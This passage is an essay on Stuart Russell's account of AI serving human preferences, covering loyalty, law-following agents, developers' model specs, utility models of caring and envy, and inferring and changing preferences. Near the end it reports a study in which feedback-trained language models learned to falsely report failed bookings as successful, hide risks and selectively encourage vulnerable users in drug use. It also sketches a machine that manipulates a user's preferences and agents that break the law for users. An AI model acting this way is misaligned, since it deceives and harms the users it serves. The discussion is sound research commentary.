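Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) defend loyal machines against Russell in *AI loyalty*. They are mainly worried about assistants that secretly serve the companies that made them, for example by steering users towards particular sellers. They want an assistant to put its user first, as a doctor or lawyer should. They reply to the story about the plane by arguing that true loyalty includes respect for the user's own values and manners, so a loyal assistant would consider other people because its user would. This reply works only if Harriet is considerate, and Russell had already said that a considerate Harriet's robot would leave the plane alone.

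For other users, Aguirre and colleagues suggest settings that let people choose how much weight their assistant gives to others, with a required minimum. In the example above, a minimum of one twentieth of the weight given to Harriet would be enough to protect the plane. More advanced assistants could learn the weight from their users' decisions, within hard ethical limits. But they admit that their arrangement would do nothing about bad actors, and expect new laws and social norms to deal with them.

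Legal scholars have since proposed building obedience to the law into the machine. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their users and break the law for them whenever they expect to get away with it. Russell's Robbie under strict liability is a henchman in this sense. The paper argues that developers should instead build agents that refuse to break important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, even if their users tell them to. The law would impose duties directly on these agents without giving them rights. In high-stakes settings, anyone who wanted to use an agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

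Law-following agents would deal with Russell's point about secrecy, provided that developers can build them. Because they would aim to obey the law itself, they would not commit crimes and then hide them, as a robot concerned only with the penalty has reason to do. The authors see liability as a useful complement, and they think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. A government staffed by henchmen could carry out illegal orders that human employees would refuse.

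The proposal is less useful against legal loopholes. Older schemes for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate a few laws into code, whereas current AI systems can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. That should help a machine work out what a law is for. But cutting in line isn't a crime, and in many places walking past a dying man isn't either, so a robot could obey every law and still behave as badly as Russell fears. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open which laws agents should follow and how much legal risk they may take.

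### What AI companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how they want their models to treat users and other people. These descriptions use roles and priorities rather than assigning the user a numerical weight.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model Claude. Claude should act on behalf of its "principals", who include users and the businesses that build products with it, and give weight to their instructions. It should also give weight to third parties' interests, but it doesn't act on their behalf. If priorities conflict, being safe and ethical should generally come before being helpful, though Claude should weigh everything together and not use helpfulness only to break ties. Claude should therefore help Harriet with dinner and refuse to delay the plane. The document mostly favours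 good judgement over strict rules, but it includes some absolute prohibitions and argues that firm rules make most sense where mistakes would do severe harm or where flexibility would invite manipulation. It acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match these aims.

OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, users direct the model's work within boundaries that OpenAI and developers set. The model should also consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of the people they affect.

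OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. This avoids the Somalia problem, since a model without that goal has no reason to leave Harriet's kitchen. It also clearly departs from Russell's first principle, which makes satisfying human preferences the machine's only objective. The hard cases lie between dinner and the plane, where helping a user does moderate harm to someone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

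### How much people care about each other

Any robot that gives weight to other people also has to decide what to do about people's feelings towards each other. Russell divides Alice's preferences into those about her own intrinsic well-being, such as warmth, food and safety, and those about Bob's. If *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> stand for their levels of well-being, their utilities are:

*U*<sub>A</sub> = *w*<sub>A</sub> + *C*<sub>AB</sub> *w*<sub>B</sub>

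*U*<sub>B</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub> + *C*<sub>BA</sub> *w*<sub>A</sub>

The caring factor *C*<sub>AB</sub> measures how much Alice cares about Bob. It is positive if she is kind, zero if she is selfish and negative if she wants him to be worse off. In Russell's model, Alice cares about Bob's well-being rather than his overall utility. Otherwise her utility would depend on his, which would depend on hers, and the equations might have no solution.

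Suppose Robbie has 10 units of resources to divide between Alice and Bob, and each person's well-being is the logarithm of what they get, so every doubling adds the same amount. Bob cares about Alice's well-being half as much as his own, and Alice cares only about her own. Alice's well-being then counts once in her utility and half as much in Bob's, for a total weight of 1.5. Bob's well-being has a weight of 1. The sum of their utilities is largest when Robbie divides the resources in proportion to these weights, giving 6 units to Alice and 4 to Bob.

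This looks unfair, since Bob gets less than Alice only because he is nicer. Russell replies that Bob may still be happier overall, and in this example he is, with a utility of 2.28 to Alice's 1.79. Russell also claims that Bob would be at peace with the result and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, because the transfer would make him less happy. That is wrong here. If Robbie moves one unit from Alice to Bob, so that each has 5, Bob's utility rises from 2.28 to 2.41.

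The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. At the point where the total is largest, a very small transfer from Alice to Bob hardly changes it. Alice is selfish, so she loses from the transfer, and Bob must therefore gain. Russell suggests thinking of Alice as Bob's newborn daughter, but the claim still fails. If Bob cares twice as much about her well-being as about his own, Robbie leaves him 2.5 units, while Bob would choose to keep 3.33. Bob also has a reason to hide his kindness. In the earlier example, if he convinces Robbie that he is as selfish as Alice, they get 5 units each, which he prefers to the 4 he gets by being honest.

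### Malice

Russell calls a negative caring factor "negative altruism". It differs from ordinary greed because Alice enjoys Bob's losses even when she gains nothing else from them. Suppose her caring factor is −0.5 and Bob doesn't care about her either way. Her malice cuts the weight of Bob's well-being to 0.5, so Robbie gives her 6.67 of the 10 units. If he ignored her malice, he would give them 5 each. Mild malice can do great harm if many people share it. Ten onlookers who each have a caring factor of −0.1 towards Bob reduce the weight of his well-being from 1 to 0.

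Harsanyi excluded cruel preferences from the sum. He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. Russell agrees that designers may put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" here. He makes a similar suggestion about revenge. A society could still use punishment to keep people in line if it weighed the harm to the offender against the value of deterrence, without counting anyone's wish to see the offender suffer.

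Excluding malicious wishes seems to conflict with Harsanyi's own test of what is good for someone. If Alice wants Bob to suffer, then by that test his suffering is good for her. Harsanyi can accept this and still deny that anyone owes it to her, but he then has to give up counting everyone's utility equally. In the example, ignoring Alice's malice leads to the same choices as counting it in full and giving Bob's utility one and a half times the weight of hers. Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights, so there is no contradiction, but the reason for protecting Bob is a moral judgement about malice that does not follow from Alice's and Bob's preferences.

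### Envy and pride

Russell thinks negative altruism comes mostly from envy and pride, and less from sadism. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood had taken the man's house, fields, animals and one of his children. When Sachs offered his sympathy, the farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

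The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things that people value partly because others have less of them. An Olympic medal is a clear example, but a house, an income or an accent can be positional too. Competition for rank is zero-sum, because one person can move up only if someone else moves down. If everyone had a loyal robot trying to make its owner's house the grandest in the street, the robots could use enormous resources without improving people's positions on average.

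In a note, Russell adds envy (*E*) and pride (*P*) to Alice's utility. Both depend on the difference between her well-being and Bob's:

*U*<sub>A</sub> = *w*<sub>A</sub> + *C*<sub>AB</sub> *w*<sub>B</sub> − *E*<sub>AB</sub>(*w*<sub>B</sub> − *w*<sub>A</sub>) + *P*<sub>AB</sub>(*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>)

= (1 + *E*<sub>AB</sub> + *P*<sub>AB</sub>) *w*<sub>A</sub> + (*C*<sub>AB</sub> − *E*<sub>AB</sub> − *P*<sub>AB</sub>) *w*<sub>B</sub>

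Envy and pride reduce the weight Alice gives to Bob's well-being, just as malice does. Russell considers ignoring them too, but he hesitates, partly because they may be essential to self-esteem. He also warns that it may be hard to tell whether Alice cares a lot about Bob but is envious, or cares about him only a little.

In his model, her choices can't reveal the difference. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.65, and her envy and pride add up to 0.5. Her utility is 1.5*w*<sub>A</sub> + 0.15*w*<sub>B</sub>, so Bob's well-being matters to her a tenth as much as her own. An Alice with a caring factor of 0.1 and no envy or pride would make exactly the same trade-offs. Yet if Robbie ignores any envy and pride when dividing the 10 units between Alice and an indifferent Bob, he should give the first Alice 3.8 units and the second 4.8. He therefore needs to know which Alice he is serving, and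 he can't learn that from more choices of this kind.

Other evidence might help Robbie distinguish Alice's caring from her envy. Russell notes that people usually envy visible things such as status and possessions, not well-being as such. If Alice is pleased when Bob recovers from an illness but unhappy when he buys a new car, Robbie has some reason to think that she is both caring and envious. He would still need assumptions about how each feeling works.

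### Leaving out every preference about other people

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a utilitarian should ignore all preferences about what other people get, including kind ones. Russell's notes cite Dworkin on equality of outcome, but not on this argument. Dworkin asks us to imagine racists who aren't ill themselves but want scarce medicine to go to a white patient instead of a black patient who needs it more. If a government counts their wishes, the black patient's treatment depends on what other people think of him. Kind wishes cause a similar problem because they count the favored person's interests twice, as when Bob's affection helped Alice get 6 of the 10 units. A patient with many friends would have a stronger claim to medicine than an equally sick patient with none.

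Harsanyi later adopted this view. In 1977 he had excluded only malicious preferences, but in a 1988 essay he proposed excluding all preferences about other people's lives, so that each person would count equally.

In the examples above, this rule gives Alice and Bob 5 units each, even if one of them is kind, cruel or envious. Robbie no longer has to separate Alice's envy from her affection, because he ignores both. Bob also has no reason to hide his kindness, and he can still be generous with his own share. The father who cares twice as much about his daughter as about himself would get 5 units and could give her 1.67 of them. Robbie would still have to decide what counts as a person's own well-being, which is hard if Bob can't be happy while his daughter is miserable. Russell acknowledges a dispute about whether the two kinds of preference can be separated, but sets it aside.

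Dworkin's rule would also exclude much of what Russell relies on elsewhere. Russell counts people's moral views among their preferences, so someone who wants to avoid severe inequality can prefer a future with less of it even if the total is smaller. But that preference is about what other people get, so the rule would exclude it. In Russell's scheme, animals are protected only by people's wishes about them. If the rule covered those wishes too, Robbie would have no reason to avoid hurting animals.

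## Can a machine learn what people want when they err and their wants change?

In most of the examples so far, Robbie knew exactly how much Alice and Bob wanted things. In practice he would have to work this out from what they do, and people often act against their own preferences. Their preferences also change, sometimes because of the machines that serve them.

### Learning from mistakes

In 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol lost a match to the program AlphaGo. In *Human Compatible*, Russell points out that Lee played one or more moves that guaranteed he would lose. A machine that took those moves at face value would conclude that he wanted to lose. The sensible conclusion is that he wanted to win but couldn't calculate far enough ahead. To reach that conclusion, a machine needs a theory of how people think as well as a record of what they do.

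People work out what others want partly by imagining what they themselves would want if they behaved the same way. Machines can't do this because they don't have human minds, so Russell suggests that researchers study the main ways people fall short of perfect rationality. One of the two leads he offers is that people act within nested routines. Someone halfway through typing a sentence thinks about how to finish it, and doesn't compare finishing it with everything else they could do that afternoon. A machine therefore has to work out which routine a person is in and what longer-term aim it serves.

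The other clue is emotion. If Harriet loses her temper and slaps ten-year-old Alice, Robbie should usually attribute the slap to frustration and poor self-control rather than a wish to hurt her. Emotions can also reveal preferences. Harriet's anger when Alice refuses to do her homework may show Robbie how much she wants Alice to do well at school.

Researchers often use a simpler model, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

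*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* E[*U*(*c*)])

The probability that a person makes choice *c* grows with the expected utility of *c*. As before, *β* measures how reliable the person is. Suppose going to bed is worth 1 more to Harriet than watching another episode of a series. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random. If *β* is 1, she goes to bed 73 percent of the time, and if it is 5, she does so 99 percent of the time.

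The model works well if mistakes are random, because they average out, but many mistakes are systematic. Suppose Harriet watches another episode nine nights out of ten and regrets it every morning. If Robbie assumes that *β* is 1, he will conclude that the episode is worth about 2.2 more to her than sleep, and each further week will make him more confident. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note that many people seem to regret the time they spend on online platforms. They argue that the cause is more fundamental than companies' incentives, so even a company that wanted its users to be happy could make Robbie's mistake.

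The model also describes Lee Sedol poorly. A person fits it exactly only if they know what every option is worth and then choose partly at random, but Lee's problem was that he didn't know what his options were worth.

### Behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that what a machine infers about people's preferences depends heavily on its theory of their mistakes. They describe a person as a goal plus a planner that turns the goal into actions. Lee wants to win, and his planner usually finds good moves. Another man might want to lose but have a planner that always gets things backwards, so that he picks the moves Lee would pick. The two men would play identically in every game, so watching them could never show which one wants to win. In symbols, if planner *p* turns goal *R* into some behaviour,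 then the reversed planner −*p*, defined by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), turns the opposite goal −*R* into the same behaviour.

Choosing the simplest of the theories that fit the evidence equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here, because the reversed theory takes only a few more symbols to write down. Some absurd theories are even simpler. One is that Lee has no goals and just makes the moves he makes. Another is that his only goal at each moment is to do exactly what he does, so he has never made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these theories are about as short as any theory that fits, when length is measured in a reasonable programming language. They argue, without a full proof, that the sensible theory is longer because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

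Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well. People must share some of these assumptions already, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational.

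This is a serious problem for a literal reading of Russell's third principle, which makes human behaviour the ultimate source of evidence about preferences. It is less serious for chapter 9, where Russell also asks for a theory of human thinking. Any sensible designer would assume that Lee more likely wanted to win than to lose. Harriet's late nights are harder to interpret, because she may lack self-control or may like the series more than she admits, and designers could reasonably disagree about which to assume.

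Looking inside the brain might help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob. She may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win his money. Or she may love him, have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better, and want him to win. Her reasoning would show which is true, but only to someone who already knew which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's confidence.

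Recent work makes more specific assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, and infers what a person's memory is like from what they do. It assumes that both the person and the machine know how their environment works, and its model of memory is probably too simple for real people.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If a machine assumes only that the person's average losses from bad choices shrink towards zero, it can learn which action they prefer in each situation, but in general nothing about how they rank the others. With stronger assumptions, based on the noisy-choice model, the machine can learn more, and its accuracy depends on how often the person has been in each situation.

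*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the idea to training on human feedback by letting *β* vary with the answers people are judging. Suppose answer A is equally likely to be better than B by 1 or worse by 1, and a rater picks A. If *β* is 2, the probability that A is better rises to 88 percent. If the machine lowers *β* to 0.2 because A may have won only by flattering the rater, the probability rises to just 55 percent. Someone still has to decide that flattery is a source of error and not something the rater wanted.

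### Are there settled preferences to find?

People often don't know what they want, unlike Harriet, who so far has had preferences even when she failed to act on them. Russell's example is the durian, a fruit that some people find delicious and others compare to sewage. He deliberately avoided trying one before the book came out, so he didn't know which group he would be in. He could have found out by tasting it, but not by thinking harder. In other cases, such as a choice between two positions in Go, people have all the information but can't work out the consequences.

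Neither kind of uncertainty is a problem for Russell's approach. He holds that there is already a fact about whether he would like durian, and Robbie could even learn it before he does, for example from Russell's genes.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised a more difficult problem. In an experiment reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), people held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one (69 percent, according to *Duration Neglect*, a web page about the experiment).

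Kahneman explained this by distinguishing an experiencing self from a remembering self, which judges an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end. Suppose the discomfort is 8 per second at 14°C and 6 per second during the extra time. The total discomfort is then 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. But if people judge each trial by the average of its worst and last moments, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 7, so they remember the long one as less unpleasant.

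Russell replies that people need not judge an experience by adding up its moments. Harriet may prefer five days with pleasure levels of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five days at 10 each, although the first set totals 40 and the second 50. A single wonderful day can also give her pleasure for years afterwards.

He is right about this, but it doesn't show that the people in the experiment had such a preference, because they may have misremembered. When people compare options described in advance, such as a short luxury cruise and a longer cheap one, they take length into account. Robbie could tell Harriet that the long trial contains all of the short one plus 30 more seconds of pain, and see whether she still chooses it.

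Robbie couldn't always ask people what they want. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, considers whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure in a milder form so that patients judge the whole episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. Even if Perrett is right, Robbie would need to know whether to go by the pain patients feel or the pain they remember.

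### When preferences change

Russell distinguishes preference update from preference change. If Harriet tries durian and discovers that she loves it, she has learned something about the preferences she already had. If a drug makes her love it, her preferences have changed.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they care about. She thinks ordinary decision theory fails for such choices, because people can't assign a utility to a life they can't imagine. Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, replied that people can treat their own utilities like anything else they are unsure of, and Russell agrees. If Harriet thinks there is a 70 percent chance that durian is worth +5 to her and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −10, its expected value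 is +0.5, so she should try it.

This reply deals with uncertainty, but change raises two puzzles. The first is whether the preferences that should count are those Harriet has when she decides or those she will have afterwards. Doctors already face this question, because people's wishes about medical treatment often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. The second is why anyone would choose to change. If Harriet prefers A to B, and knows that an experience would make her choose B, she seems to have a good reason to avoid that experience.

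In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values that a person's past, present and future selves give each option. Suppose Harriet is thinking of leaving the city for a farm. If she stays, she will always value her life at 10. She values life on the farm at only 4 now, but would value it at 12 once she had lived there. If her present and future selves count equally, the farm scores 8 and she should stay. She should move only if her future self gets more than three quarters of the weight. The method allows her to choose a change in her preferences, but someone has to set the weights. It also requires her selves to measure utility on the same scale, which raises Jevons's problem of comparing utilities between people, but within one person.

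Russell's examples differ on whether earlier preferences should override later ones. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. His earlier preferences should clearly win. But in a note, Russell imagines people in 2019 building machines that will always follow the preferences of 2019, because they expect people in 2099 to have shallow ones. He compares this to a constitution that nobody can amend. If the people of 2099 deliberate properly and decide to override the old preferences, he thinks they should be able to, since they have to live with the consequences. The two cases differ in how the preferences changed. The Sirens' song bypassed Ulysses' judgement, whereas the people of 2099 have used theirs.

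Some changes are harder to classify. The philosopher Jon Elster described preferences that adapt to what is possible, using the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people who live with poverty or oppression often learn to want little, so satisfying their preferences can leave them badly off. Suppose a college has one free place, which is worth 5 to Alice but only 2 to Bob, because he has grown up believing that college is not for people like him. A machine that adds up utilities gives the place to Alice, so Bob's low expectations deprive him of the chance to outgrow them.

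Russell has a partial answer, because he defines preferences by how people would rank whole lives if they could experience them in advance. If Bob would prefer the life with college after experiencing both, then he has wanted it all along. But if his upbringing has changed what he cares about, he may experience both lives and still choose the one without it. Nussbaum's solution is to guarantee everyone certain basic opportunities, whatever they currently want. That protects Bob, but it requires a judgement about what is good for people, which Russell hoped machines could avoid. Also, not every adaptation is harmful. A pianist with arthritis who comes to love gardening has adapted to what is possible, and her new preference doesn't need correcting.

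### Machines that change what people want

A machine that has to satisfy people's preferences has an incentive to change them so that they are easier to satisfy. Russell claims in his opening chapter that click-maximising social media feeds already do this, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

A system that plans ahead does have an incentive to change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a system that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video is worth −100 to him, but it changes him so that each later one is worth +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, the system gains by changing him if it shows at least three videos, and ten videos are worth 800 in total.

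It is much less clear that real feeds had learned to do this by 2019. A system that only looks for the item most likely to get a click now does not take into account what the user will want next month. It may still change people as a side effect, but Russell claims that the algorithm learns to change them to increase its reward.

The evidence for his political claim is weaker still. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. After three months, they found no significant effect on political polarisation. The experiment was short and most other people's feeds stayed the same, so it doesn't rule out a slow effect on a whole society. But it doesn't support the idea that click-maximising feeds revived fascism. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell still says that the algorithms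 learn to manipulate people, but he says only that this "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism.

There is better evidence that language models can learn to manipulate people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models to get good ratings from simulated users. When a flight booking failed, the model learned to tell users falsely that it had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and later gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

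In therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2 percent of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them in things like drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the first model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips.

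The experiment shows that a system trained for approval can learn by itself to manipulate users, and to do so selectively. But the users were language models, so it doesn't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, too short to show lasting changes in what people want.

Uncertainty about preferences, which normally makes Robbie cautious, can make this worse. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that is almost sure that preferences created by manipulation don't count. Suppose Robbie thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they do. Leaving Harriet alone is worth 60. Manipulating her into wanting something very easy to provide is worth 59.9 by her original preferences and 100 by her new ones. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.99 × 59.9 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 60.3, so he does it.

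### Whose judgement should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a machine could use when people's preferences change. None of them works well in every case.

| What the machine aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What people want at each moment | It can gain by making them easier to please |
| What they will approve of at the end | It can ignore any objections they had before it changed them |
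| What they wanted at the start | It can lock in old views, or push people into lives they come to hate |
| What they would have wanted without the machine | It gives up on helping people improve their views beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
| What they want at each moment, without altering how their views develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| What they want right now, ignoring the future | It is less capable, and may still offer clickbait |
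| One set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and the machine may still push people away from it |
| Only what is at least as good as doing nothing, by every set of preferences they could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The third standard fails for Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A machine that goes by his original wishes encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he is. The last standard is the safest, but in Bob's case it permits the machine only to do nothing, because his original preferences rank seeing any conspiracy video below that. This holds even though he would want the videos once he became a conspiracy theorist.

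Carroll and colleagues suggest that machines may still be able to make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change even though they have no complete theory of how to do it.

### Meta-preferences

Russell suggests that machines should learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their preferences may change. He is interested in the process of change rather than its outcome. If Harriet says she would like to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. But she may also think that travelling, debating with thoughtful people or spending time alone would improve her preferences, without knowing what they would become. Russell calls such processes "preference-neutral".

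He prefers this to "nudges", such as enrolling people in a pension scheme unless they opt out, because a nudge depends on someone else's idea of a better life. A neutral alternative would be a tool that shows people the long-term consequences of their decisions and lets them choose.

The eight standards don't test Russell's suggestion directly. In Carroll and colleagues' model, people can judge what the machine does, but they can't directly judge a change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such judgments to the model.

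But meta-preferences can also change. A feed could first persuade Harriet that hours of scrolling are a good way to explore ideas, and then change her politics with her approval. Bob may well approve of the videos that made him a conspiracy theorist. Robbie could follow the meta-preferences people had before they met him, but that would lock in their early views about how to learn, much as the third standard locks in their early preferences.

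Russell admits that some people will strongly disagree about which processes are neutral. Parents in a strict religious community may expect foreign travel to weaken their children's faith, and they may be right. Neutrality also depends on how well someone can predict the effects. Harriet may have no idea how a year abroad would affect her politics, but a machine with records of millions of travellers could make a good guess. By recommending one country over another, it could in effect choose her new views, even though she would have approved of either trip.

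Russell also considers going beyond neutral processes and deliberately giving people more concern for others and less sadism, pride and envy. He finds this tempting, but urges "extreme caution" in engineering preferences on a global scale.

Russell's own formula for caring gives a further reason for caution. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a well-being of 5 and don't care about each other, so their utilities add up to 10. If a machine makes each of them care about the other as much as about themselves, both utilities rise to 10 and the total rises to 20, although neither person's well-being has changed. A machine that maximised the total, and counted the preferences it had created, would therefore have a reason to make people care more about each other even if their well-being fell slightly.
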